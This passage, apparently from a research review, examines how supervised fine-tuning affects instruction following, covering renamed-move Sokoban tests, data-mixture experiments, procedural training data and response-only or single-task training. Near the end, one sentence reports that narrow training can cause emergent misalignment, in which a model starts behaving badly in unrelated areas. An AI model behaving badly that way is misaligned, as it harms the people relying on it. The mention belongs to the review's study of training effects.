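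A model that had lost the ability to solve the puzzle would also score zero. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers built what they call a fake environment, where the prompt specifies numbers but the scoring program accepts only the original words. Only a model that can still solve the puzzle and ignores the renaming would succeed there. Qwen solved 93% of the fake puzzles and Llama 90%, close to their scores on ordinary ones.

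The card game gave the same result for Llama, which solved 71% of problems with the usual values, none when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and 68% when the prompt announced new values but the program scored answers by the old ones. Qwen, by contrast, solved about a quarter of the problems with new values and only 1% of those where the new values were announced but not used, so frozen prompts do not explain all of its errors.

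If the diagnosis is right, varying the prompt during training should help. For every Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words and stated in the prompt which direction each one meant. Qwen then solved between 84% and 92% of puzzles with the three unseen sets of names, and none of the fake ones. Its score with the original names fell from 98% to 91%. The objective and the puzzles were the same as before, so supervised fine-tuning does not in itself make a model ignore its instructions.

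Another test supports the idea that the models lost an ability they already had. The researchers added a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of the renamed puzzles even though the training prompt never varied, but it solved 77% of ordinary puzzles instead of 92%. Earlier studies cited by Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes a model less, which may be part of the reason it preserves instruction following.

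Training on one fixed instruction can look beneficial if the test changes only the instruction's wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each run trained on a single instruction and tested on paraphrases of it. Fine-tuning reduced the variation in scores between paraphrases by 54–71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores varied less to begin with and showed no clear change in variation.

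This is consistent with the Sokoban result. A model that ignores its instruction gives the same answer however someone phrases the request, which is good when the meaning stays the same but causes serious errors when it changes. Choi's tests kept the meaning constant, so they cannot show whether the smaller models interpreted the paraphrases more accurately or were less influenced by them.

### What kind of variety helps

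Training with random names for moves prepared the models for other names. In the card game, the researchers trained Llama with face cards worth varying amounts, such as 7, 8 and 9. It then solved 64% of problems in which face cards counted as 5, but only 10% of those in which they counted as 12. Both tests change the instruction in the same way, but the second also required unfamiliar arithmetic, because 12 had never occurred as a number in the training problems. Varying the face-card values did little to prepare the model for that arithmetic.

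Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, describe more exactly which kind of variety matters for compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. They used COGS, a test in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. They trained small transformers on the test's own data, so their results are not direct evidence about pre-trained models.

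In one part of COGS, the word "hedgehog" appears in training only as the subject of a sentence, and the test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog." Transformers usually get these sentences right. In another part, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, and the test uses such phrases as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Transformers trained on the original data score 0% on these. Several researchers have concluded that the architecture can handle words in new roles but not new structures.

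Moisio and colleagues argue that the cause is in the data, because COGS contains many different nouns but very few ways to build a noun phrase. They define type diversity as the number of different constructions that produce a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one construction, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another. Adding more nouns therefore doesn't change the type diversity of noun phrases.

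Their first experiment used phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship". When these appeared in training as both subjects and objects, accuracy on "The pizza in the oven burned" and similar sentences rose from 0% to 32.0%, but varied widely between runs. When they appeared only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. The additional phrases helped only when they occurred in both roles, which is evidence that all noun phrases are interchangeable. In a related version of the data, adding 60% more sentences with the original structures left accuracy at about 2%.

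This may explain why unfamiliar parts had so little effect in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment. A third of their ordinary test expressions contained a sub-expression missing from the training set. The model did worse on these expressions, but no worse than on others with the same number of operators. Regular expressions over two letters have only three operators, and a random sample of 1,000 expressions uses each operator in many positions. The hard collection was a much narrower sample, and the model trained on it failed on ordinary expressions.

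Pre-trained models have an advantage on such tests. Moisio and colleagues cite a study in which these models handled the COGS sentences easily because they had already been trained on the structure elsewhere. The variety that matters for a base model includes everything in its pre-training text, so it is hard to predict how many new instructions a given skill requires.

### What varied prompts leave hard

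Training on varied prompts fixed the models' failure to use the instruction, but it did not make them better at the task itself. On Sokoban puzzles with a larger grid and two boxes, Qwen solved 19% after training on fixed prompts and 9% after training on varied prompts. Lin and colleagues made more progress on hard problems by training on written reasoning as well as answers. The table shows Llama's success rates in the card game. In the last column, the prompt gives new values but the program scores by the old ones, so a lower success rate is better.

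| Training | Face cards = 10 | = 5 | = 7 | = 12 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
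| Reinforcement learning | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

In this game, reasoning alone almost removed the fixed-prompt problem, perhaps because a model that writes out its calculation has to state what each card is worth. Reasoning was less reliable in Sokoban, where Qwen trained on reasoning with fixed prompts solved 80% of puzzles with numbered moves but only 22% with arbitrary symbols. When the training prompts also varied, it solved 98% with numbered moves and 100% with arbitrary symbols, and its score on the hardest puzzles rose from 28% to 40%.

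These results weaken the case that reinforcement learning itself makes models generalise. The models in Lin and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs also wrote out their reasoning. In the card game, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning did better than reinforcement learning on every test except the five-card one. Some of the advantage that Chu and colleagues found may therefore come from the form of the answers.

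But Lin and colleagues' comparison does not clearly favor supervised fine-tuning either. The reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that they had first trained on each game by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. Their method therefore still uses reinforcement learning, but on the teacher model. When they trained Llama on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, its success rate was only 43% even on ordinary puzzles. They rewarded it for matching an expert's next move, not for finishing the puzzle. For every method, they also chose the checkpoint with the best average over the reported tests, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

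Longer training helps in some cases. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on long written solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but gained little in other subjects and became worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the base model in all three areas. They conclude that some reports of memorisation come from stopping training too early. However, more training does not solve the problem of frozen prompts. In Lin and colleagues' runs on answers alone, success with renamed moves rose briefly and then collapsed as training continued.

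Ren and colleagues also found a case where repetition helped more than variety. With the same number of training steps, a model scored 59.9% on graduate-level science questions after eight passes over 2,500 problems, and 46.8% after one pass over 20,000 problems. In string rewriting, by contrast, a million rules with one example each worked well. Long solutions are harder to learn than short replacements, so a model may need to see each one several times before it learns anything general.

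The same researchers tested how far practice on one rule task carries over to ordinary work. They trained models on reasoning from Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on the science questions and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming problems. The researchers attribute this to habits such as checking results and abandoning dead ends, which weaker models imitated mainly by writing more. But on a test of instructions with checkable requirements, scores fell in all three models trained on Countdown, from 64.2% to 61.3% in the strongest and from 51.1% to 39.6% in the weakest. The task in Countdown is always the same and only the numbers change, so a model can practice reasoning with little need to read the instruction. The frozen-prompt problem may therefore account for part of the loss.

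## Whether findings from rule tasks carry over to ordinary training data

The argument for rule tasks contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that experiments on rules predict which ordinary training sets will work, so researchers can test ideas cheaply before they pay for real data. The second is that rules are themselves good training data.

### Code models and a few general requests

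Zhang and colleagues tested the first claim on programming. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a base model for code, on 20,000 coding requests and answers from OSS-Instruct, which was generated with GPT-3.5-turbo. They then replaced some of these examples with general requests from the Alpaca dataset, and did the same with a second base model, CodeQwen.

The tests were HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and MBPP, a larger set of short ones. Each has a stricter version that runs more checks on the same problems. The averages in the table cover all four scores.

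| Coding examples | Alpaca examples | DeepSeek, HumanEval | DeepSeek, MBPP | DeepSeek, average | CodeQwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 62.2 | 75.7 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 67.1 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 64.6 | 76.4 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.6 | 73.9 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

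Both models did best when Alpaca made up a tenth of the data. DeepSeek-Coder's score of 67.1 is also higher than the 66.4 it reached with 75,000 coding examples alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a varied training set can work better than a much larger set of one kind.

The differences are small, however. Almost all of DeepSeek-Coder's gain comes from HumanEval, where it solved ten more of the 164 problems, raising its score from 62.2 to 68.3. If those problems are a random sample of possible ones, a single score near 65 has a standard error of about 3.7 points. The average also counts these problems twice, because the benchmark's stricter version reuses them.

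The advantage over 75,000 coding examples is weaker still. It consists of three HumanEval problems and 1.3 points on the stricter MBPP, with no difference on the other two tests. The training method apparently differed too, since according to the 2024 version of the paper, the larger runs updated all the weights instead of using LoRA.

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They always took the most probable token when generating answers, which removes chance from the answers but not from the training. They also chose the best mixture by its score on the test problems, which makes that mixture look better than it is. In the row with 4,000 Alpaca examples, the two models have identical scores on all four tests. This may be a copying error, probably in CodeQwen's results, which decline smoothly except for the 66.0 in that row.

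However, all ten mixtures in the table beat the model trained on code alone, as did all four mixtures of OSS-Instruct and Alpaca with 75,000 examples in total. These 14 comparisons share only three baseline runs, so a single baseline that scored low by chance could account for a whole group, but it is less likely that all three did. A small benefit from some general data is therefore plausible, though its size is uncertain.

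It is less clear that variety causes the benefit. If it did, adding a third kind of data should help further. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing half of the Alpaca examples with reasoning problems from the CoT Collection. The average rose in three of seven comparisons, one of them against the suspect CodeQwen score, and fell in the other four. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the exact ratio.

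The peak at a tenth resembles their result with algebraic rules, where accuracy was also highest when a tenth of the examples came from outside the speciality. But the code results appeared in the May 2024 version of the paper and the algebra experiment only in a later one, so the algebra result did not predict the code result. The string-rewriting results had led them to expect only that some mixture would beat code alone. A tenth is also not always the best share, since with 75,000 examples the best mixtures contained between 1% and 3% of other data.

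### General-purpose models

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 as a general assistant. They started with UltraInteract, a collection of multi-step problems in mathematics, coding and logic. They then added either more UltraInteract examples or examples from two broader collections, Alpaca and OpenOrca. The tests covered coding, mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed each instruction.

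They report that every mixture beat UltraInteract alone at the same total size, by up to 16% in relative terms. The table lists IFEval separately from the average of the other tests. The added data came to 10,000 examples in the first row and 20,000 in the others.

| Total examples | UltraInteract only: IFEval | Other tests | OpenOrca added: IFEval | Other tests | Alpaca added: IFEval | Other tests |
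|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3 | 47.3 | 43.9 | 49.0 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 50.3 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 37.1 | 50.9 |
| 60,000 | 22.0 | 50.4 | 46.7 | 49.8 | 31.9 | 47.9 |
| 80,000 | 24.7 | 51.6 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 33.0 | 50.8 |

With 20,000 examples, more varied training data helped everywhere. A model trained on half UltraInteract and half Alpaca scored 51.5 on the other tests, about the same as one trained on 80,000 UltraInteract examples.

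With 40,000 or more examples, the benefit is almost entirely on IFEval. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 mixtures at these sizes, including some in which only half of the added data came from a broader collection. Models trained on the mixtures scored on average 14.6 points higher on IFEval than models trained on UltraInteract alone, and 0.02 points higher on the other benchmarks. On those other benchmarks, seven mixtures did better and five did worse, and the largest gain was 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues again report no repeated runs.

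The published columns are not fully consistent. With 60,000 examples, 20,000 of them from OpenOrca, the overall average is 45.6, which is below both the IFEval score and the average of the other tests, though an average of the two would have to fall between them. The overall figure may use a stricter version of the IFEval score. Because of this inconsistency, we can't calculate IFEval's exact share of the overall gain, but the comparison without IFEval is not affected.

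These results do not support the paper's claim that variety improves performance even on reasoning tasks such as mathematics, except perhaps with the smallest training sets. But they fit the string-rewriting experiments better than that claim suggests, because those experiments were meant to isolate instruction following from knowledge and reasoning, and instruction following is what improved.

Another, simpler explanation is that OpenOrca and Alpaca resemble IFEval's prompts more closely than UltraInteract does, because they contain ordinary requests rather than problems to solve. Training on ordinary requests of one narrow kind would help test this. If it raised IFEval scores as much as OpenOrca did, resemblance would be enough to explain the gain.

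### Variety against quantity in other studies

The best independent evidence for variety comes from tool use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by calling programs, such as a web search or a financial database. They compared two training sets of 48,000 examples each, with solutions written by the same teacher model. One set used only two tools, for searching and browsing the web. The other used 373 tools, some general and some from finance, biology, medicine and academic research. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained with two tools averaged 22.51, and the one trained with 373 averaged 32.15.

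Variety also made up for having fewer examples. Chen and colleagues kept the training set at 12,000 examples and increased the number of fields from one to four. The model trained on four fields did better on unfamiliar tests than one trained on 48,000 examples of web research.

The kind of variety also mattered in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Adding examples with new combinations of the same finance tools improved performance a little, but the gains soon levelled off. When they also added tools from other fields, performance improved more and for longer. This agrees with the string-rewriting experiments, in which networks that learned thousands of rules from one restricted family failed on all others.

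Some of the advantage may come from relevance, because the tests, like the training data, included finance and medicine. Supervised fine-tuning on the full set raised the model's score on a finance benchmark from 2.0 to 28.0, but only from 10.8 to 13.2 on a software engineering benchmark, which had no matching field in the training data. A wide range of tools is more likely to include something close to the test, just as a larger sample of tasks was in the FLAN experiments.

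Other studies found that mixing sources made models worse. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), which compares sets of reasoning problems, a model trained on questions from the single best mathematics source averaged 37.6 across code, mathematics and science tests, while one trained on a mix of 16 sources averaged 33.8. Nearly all the loss was in mathematics, where the score fell from 60.1 to 50.3. *HoneyBee* (2025) reports a similar result for models that reason about images. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 41.3 when trained on the best source, 39.3 on the best two and 39.7 on the best four.

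These experiments confound variety with quality, since adding sources to the best one means adding worse ones. This problem can't arise in string rewriting, where every rule is equally good. Anyone assembling a real training set has to deal with it, so experiments on rules alone give only limited support for the advice to diversify. The two studies also varied the sources of the problems much more than the tasks the model had to perform. They are evidence against variety as a general recipe, but not against the claim that following new instructions requires training on varied instructions.

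In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), selecting examples for the variety of reasoning strategies in their solutions worked better than selecting for the variety of question topics. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) presents a method that chooses examples mainly by how much each one helps a model with related instructions when placed in the prompt. The examples it selected for Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.215, where a score above 1 means better than training on the whole collection. The method has two steps for ensuring variety. Removing one lowered the score to 1.140 and removing the other lowered it to 1.155, so variety contributed, but much of the benefit remained in each case.

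The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that structure and quality matter more than scale in reasoning data. Findings from rule tasks and real data therefore both suggest that quantity alone is a poor goal. Experiments with ordinary language tasks in 2021 and 2022 had already suggested this.

None of these studies found the sharp threshold seen in string rewriting, which was the more surprising result there. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, scores on unseen tasks rose steadily with the number of training tasks. Pre-trained models may already have seen enough instructions to be past any threshold. Each ordinary task may also have its own threshold, so an average over many tasks would rise smoothly. Either way, the figure of a few hundred rules can't be used to decide how large a real collection should be.

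### SQL queries as training examples

An early test of the second claim used SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *From Zero to Hero*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) generated about 200,000 examples by filling query templates with column names and values from real tables. With a table of Olympic host cities, a query might select the earliest host city in Greece. A database program computed the correct answer to each query. The researchers mixed these examples with 600,000 from the FLAN collection and used them to continue training FLAN-T5, a T5 model already tuned on that collection.

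The models are obsolete, but the comparison is still informative. The three-billion-parameter model improved from 39.5 to 50.2 on WikiTableQuestions, which asks questions about tables in plain English, and from 21.4 to 26.5 on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems without tables. Its averages on two broad benchmarks hardly changed, from 49.3 to 49.1 on MMLU and from 41.0 to 40.9 on BIG-Bench Hard. Within BIG-Bench Hard, its score rose by 1.2 points on algorithmic tasks and fell by 1.4 on language tasks.

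Liu and colleagues took the tables in the added data from the training set of WikiTableQuestions, though they included no English questions about tables. They also chose the final checkpoint partly by its score on that benchmark's validation questions. They compared the result with the original FLAN-T5, not with a copy given the same amount of further training on FLAN examples alone.

The English instruction in the synthetic examples was always "Execute SQL on the table", so a model could ignore it and do just as well, as Lin and colleagues' models did with a list of moves that never changed. The query could be called the instruction, since it varied and the model had to read it, but the test questions were in English. The models must have carried over the skill of finding, filtering and comparing values, while the ability to read an English request came from FLAN. The experiment is evidence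 that a program can generate useful practice in a skill, but not that rules teach models to follow requests.

Part of the benefit didn't require training. When Liu and colleagues put SQL queries and their results into the prompt of a version of GPT-3, its score on WikiTableQuestions rose from 40.4 to 52.9. With ten examples, this was 1.5 points below its score with real questions. The model could already answer such questions, and the queries helped it use that ability.

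### Procedural data in recent training

Recent studies use a much wider range of generated tasks. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, wrote 50 generators for problems in areas such as logic, planning, regular expressions, term rewriting and code. They fine-tuned base models on a mixture of web text and ordinary instruction data, then replaced 20% of the tokens with generated problems. They compared their collection with Reasoning Gym, SynLogic and Procedural Warmup. The table shows the results for SmolLM3-3B-Base, averaged over five training runs.

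| Generated data | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BIG-Bench Hard, algorithmic | MMLU without formal subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

The one large improvement is on DROP, which asks questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic. The other gains from Reasoning Core are between 0.6 and 1.7 points. The three other collections lowered the score on the algorithmic tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, even though those tasks are the closest to what the generators produce. Generated problems can therefore help a real task without harming general ability, but this depends on the collection. Sileo and colleagues did not test open-ended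 requests or models larger than three billion parameters. In *Reasoning Core*, an earlier paper on the same project, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) report that mixing generated problems into pre-training also improves reasoning and does not harm language modelling.

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that whether gains on fictional questions carried over to real ones depended on the training method. They generated small fictional worlds and questions about them, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" Reinforcement learning on 10,000 of these questions improved models on real questions that require combining facts from several documents. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved by 56% to 131% in relative terms. Supervised fine-tuning on generated solutions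 improved performance on the fictional questions but not on the real ones. Reinforcement learning on real questions worked best.

This seems to contradict the gains that Liu and colleagues and Sileo and colleagues obtained with supervised fine-tuning. Both teams mixed generated examples with a larger amount of ordinary data, which may have kept the models from adapting too closely to the artificial format. They also trained on short answers, whereas Kabra and colleagues trained on solution steps. When Sileo and colleagues compared the two for parsing and for finding paths in a graph, correct transcripts of the algorithm consistently worked worse than the answer alone, even after the researchers shortened them. In Lin and colleagues' card game, by contrast, written reasoning helped a great deal. That reasoning came from a language model that had learned the game, so a model may learn more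 from another model's reasoning than from a transcript of an algorithm.

Models can also train on formal data before they see any ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) first trained small models to carry out operations such as sorting a sequence or removing its duplicates, then trained them on ordinary data. About two million tokens of formal data, 0.3% of the amount of web text that followed, let a model reach the usual loss with 55% of that text. The same amount of formal data reduced the code needed to 67% of the usual amount, and about ten million tokens reduced the mathematics needed to 86%.

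Shuffling the artificial sequences removed the benefit in small diagnostic tests, so the models must have learned something from their structure. More artificial data did not always help. The gains persisted in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and after further fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and performed standard tasks, but not whether they could follow new instructions. Their results suggest that models can learn operations that language also requires, such as copying and comparing, from rules well before they learn what a request is.

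### What rule tasks save and what they leave out

Generating examples with a program avoids the cost of paid writers, but people still have to write and check the program. When Sileo and colleagues audited the other collections, they confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators. One scoring program gave full marks to any answer that wasn't empty. In another case, the constraints in the problem could contradict the stored solution.

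Rule tasks are designed to leave out factual knowledge. Jiang and colleagues note that procedural data cannot directly provide facts, and Kabra and colleagues' tests included the relevant documents in the prompt. Many real requests come without such documents. In a medical experiment in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.3 on the medical part of MMLU after training on the full collection, 65.3 with the best 30% of it, and 45.7 with a random 30%. Even careful selection removed some of what the model needed for that test, although the model trained on the selected data did slightly better on another medical exam.

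Ambiguity and intent are harder to add because a generator needs a definition of the correct output. It cannot produce a request like "Make this email friendlier", which has several good answers, the best of which depends on who will read the email. Most requests from InstructGPT's customers were open-ended in this way. Following a string-rewriting rule never requires a model to infer what someone wants, recognize that a request is unclear, or decide which of two wishes matters more.

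Real datasets for such requests don't have to be large. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks with grading criteria written by experts. The share of criteria the model met on new tasks rose by 15.5 points to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The smaller model was trained on single requests, yet its score for retaining instructions over a long conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. The training used reinforcement learning, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of supervised training on rules, but they weaken the assumption that rules are the only affordable option.

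The cost argument is strongest for experiments on how learning works, such as the string-rewriting study, which used dozens of controlled training runs. It is much weaker for choosing a training mixture. Zhang and colleagues downloaded their real datasets for free and ran their experiments on a single graphics processor, so testing a mixture directly was also inexpensive, and only a direct test could show how much general data to include. Rules are a useful supplement to training data when they exercise a skill that the real task requires and ordinary instructions make up most of the mixture.

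## Removing parts of the training pairs to see what matters

Comparing whole training sets shows which pairs help a model but not which part of a pair the model learns from, so researchers have changed the training data one aspect at a time. They have removed the meaning from instructions, left instructions out, added errors to responses, and kept only one kind of task. Pre-trained models often still learn to follow instructions from the altered data.

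### Definitions without meaning and examples with wrong answers

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from Wang and colleagues' Super-NaturalInstructions collection and tested it on 119 others. In one version of the data, they reduced each task definition to a description of the permitted output. A classification task kept only its list of labels, and most tasks that call for free text lost their definition entirely. They reduced the definitions in the test prompts in the same way.

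The resulting model did almost as well as one trained and tested with full definitions. In a second experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but gave a worked example with a wrong answer in the right format. This hardly lowered performance with up to 50 training examples per task, and lowered it a little with 200. Wrong answers mattered more in the test prompts, where they lowered every model's score.

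Much of the benefit of tuning came from learning the format. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's answers to classification tasks were permitted labels, and 12.8% were correct. Training on a single example of each task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. A program that picks a permitted label at random scores 42.6%, so learning to answer with a label could account for the whole improvement. With 200 examples per task, the model got 52% correct, slightly better than guessing.

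Format also explains part of T0's poor result on this collection. On classification tasks, T0 gave a permitted label only 65% of the time. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose among the labels, its score rose from 34.0 to 51.3, while their own model scored 47.1 under the same condition.

The prompts with reduced definitions still contained two correct examples, and the prompts with a wrong example still contained the full definition. A model that can infer the task from one of these sources can do it with little help from the other, so these experiments don't show that the models ignored their prompts. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 varied requests. Without further training, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 with full definitions to 34.8 with reduced ones, so this model did rely on the definitions.

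Training on damaged instructions does little harm. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned four Qwen and Llama models on about 123,000 pairs, after deleting, inserting, replacing, reordering or misspelling words in up to 100% of the instructions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.1% on MMLU after training on clean instructions and 78.6% after training on damaged ones. When the test instructions were all damaged as well, it scored 71.4% after clean training and 72.8% after damaged training.

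MMLU is a weak test of instruction following. The smaller Qwen model scored 74.3% before tuning, after tuning on clean instructions, and after tuning on damaged ones. TruthfulQA, which measures how often answers are both true and informative, is more useful because tuning changed the scores substantially. In a separate run, Llama-8B improved from 33.5% to 60.2% after training on one of the datasets, and to 61.3% after training on the same pairs with the words of every instruction shuffled.

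A shuffled instruction still contains all its words, and Alajrami and colleagues did not change the accompanying input, so a model could often guess the task. Losing a key word did more harm. One test question asked which sentence had the correct adjective order. A tuned model answered correctly when the question contained misspellings or lacked minor words, but failed when "following" replaced "correct".

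### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions. They kept the chat format but left the user's turn empty, so nothing in the training objective connected a response to a request. They expected this to produce a useless model and first ran the experiment only as a check during another project.

Llama-2-7B followed instructions after training on responses alone. It won 43.3% of comparisons with the copy trained on full pairs, while the base model won 2.4%. One possible explanation is that responses often begin by restating the request, which would put the instruction back into the training data. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of the responses do this. They removed most of the restatements and repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, and the win rate hardly changed.

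They suggest that the base model already connects requests with suitable responses but considers other continuations more likely. To test this, they took two random pairs, (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′), and checked whether

$$p_{\theta}(y \mid x) > p_{\theta}(y' \mid x)$$

For example, after a request for a tiramisu recipe, the recipe should be more probable than a good answer to an unrelated question. A model whose probabilities didn't depend on the request would pass half the time. Instruction tuning did not improve this ability in either model. The base Llama model passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

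Training on responses could then work without teaching the model which answer fits, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that after the tiramisu request, a base model gives another request a probability of one in a thousand, the recipe one in a million, and an unrelated answer one in a billion. If training makes everything that looks like an assistant's response 10,000 times more probable, the recipe rises to one in a hundred and becomes the most likely of the three.

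The ranking test is fairly easy, because a model can pass by matching a request and a response that both mention mascarpone. It shows that base models connect the topics of requests and responses, but not that they can carry out a request with several exact conditions. Including instructions in training also made some difference, since the model trained on full pairs still won more than half the comparisons.

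### Training on a single task

Perhaps the model only needs to learn what good responses look like in general. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training on responses that would be wrong for most requests. They trained each model on only one kind of pair, such as a poem's title and text. The table shows how often each model beat one tuned on a broad set of pairs.

| Training data | Number of examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
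|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When someone asked the poetry model how the US states got their names, it explained in prose. The answers were worse than those of a properly tuned model, but every dataset except chess produced a large improvement over the base model.

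The chess models replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues think this is partly because games begin with one of a few standard moves, so the models learned to start that way almost regardless of the prompt. The chess prompts also contained only the players' ratings, so nothing in the training data resembled a request.

The mathematics model answered in the format of its training solutions when a problem resembled those in its training data. Its other answers were mostly ordinary, but they often ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how the training solutions mark the final result.

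This helps reconcile the experiment with Lin and colleagues' work on Sokoban, where models trained on fixed prompts ignored new names for the moves. The renamed prompts were almost identical to the training prompts, so the models responded as they had been trained to. A request for a recipe is so unlike a mathematics problem that the fine-tuning has much less influence, and the model relies on what it learned in pre-training. Narrow training can therefore make a model ignore small changes to its instructions while it still follows completely different ones.

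Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a model tuned for one purpose as they would test a general chatbot. Narrow training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to behave badly in unrelated areas.

### Three rules in place of training

If such different kinds of training all lead to instruction following, the necessary change may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tried to write it by hand. Their program leaves the base model's parameters alone and gives each possible next token *w* a score *r*, which depends on the text *x* so far. The adjusted probability is

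$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A token's score is the sum of three rules:

1. The end marker gains a score that rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens.
2. Fifteen tokens have a fixed score everywhere. For example, the angle bracket that opens a formatting marker gets −4.
3. Every token that the response has already used gets −1.5.

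Compared with a token that has no score, the angle bracket keeps about 2% of its weight and a repeated token keeps about 22%. The first rule makes the end marker about 400 times more likely after 100 tokens and about 3.3 million times more likely after 250. The rules correct three faults of the base model: it goes on too long, it repeats the prompt's formatting or declines to answer, and it restates its first sentence in different words.

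With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned copy, about the same as the best single-task model. Removing the first rule lowered this to 10.4%, removing the second to 16.3%, and removing the third to 14.3%. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so the connection between request and answer must come from the base model.

Hewitt and colleagues chose the rules and scores by trial and error on a separate set of requests, and they doubt that training on a single task teaches a model these particular rules. The experiment shows that a very simple change can be enough to get passable answers, but it does not show that instruction tuning consists of such a change.

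### Wrong responses in the right format

Misleading examples in a prompt did little harm in Kung and Peng's experiments, but errors in the responses a model trains on can do much more. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Hewitt and colleagues used. A program put a realistic mistake into each solution, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and usually carried it through to the final answer. When all the training solutions contained errors, average accuracy fell from 43.61% to 13.80%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct.

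The damage disappeared when the researchers followed this training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy then reached about 60%, regardless of how many of the earlier solutions had been wrong.

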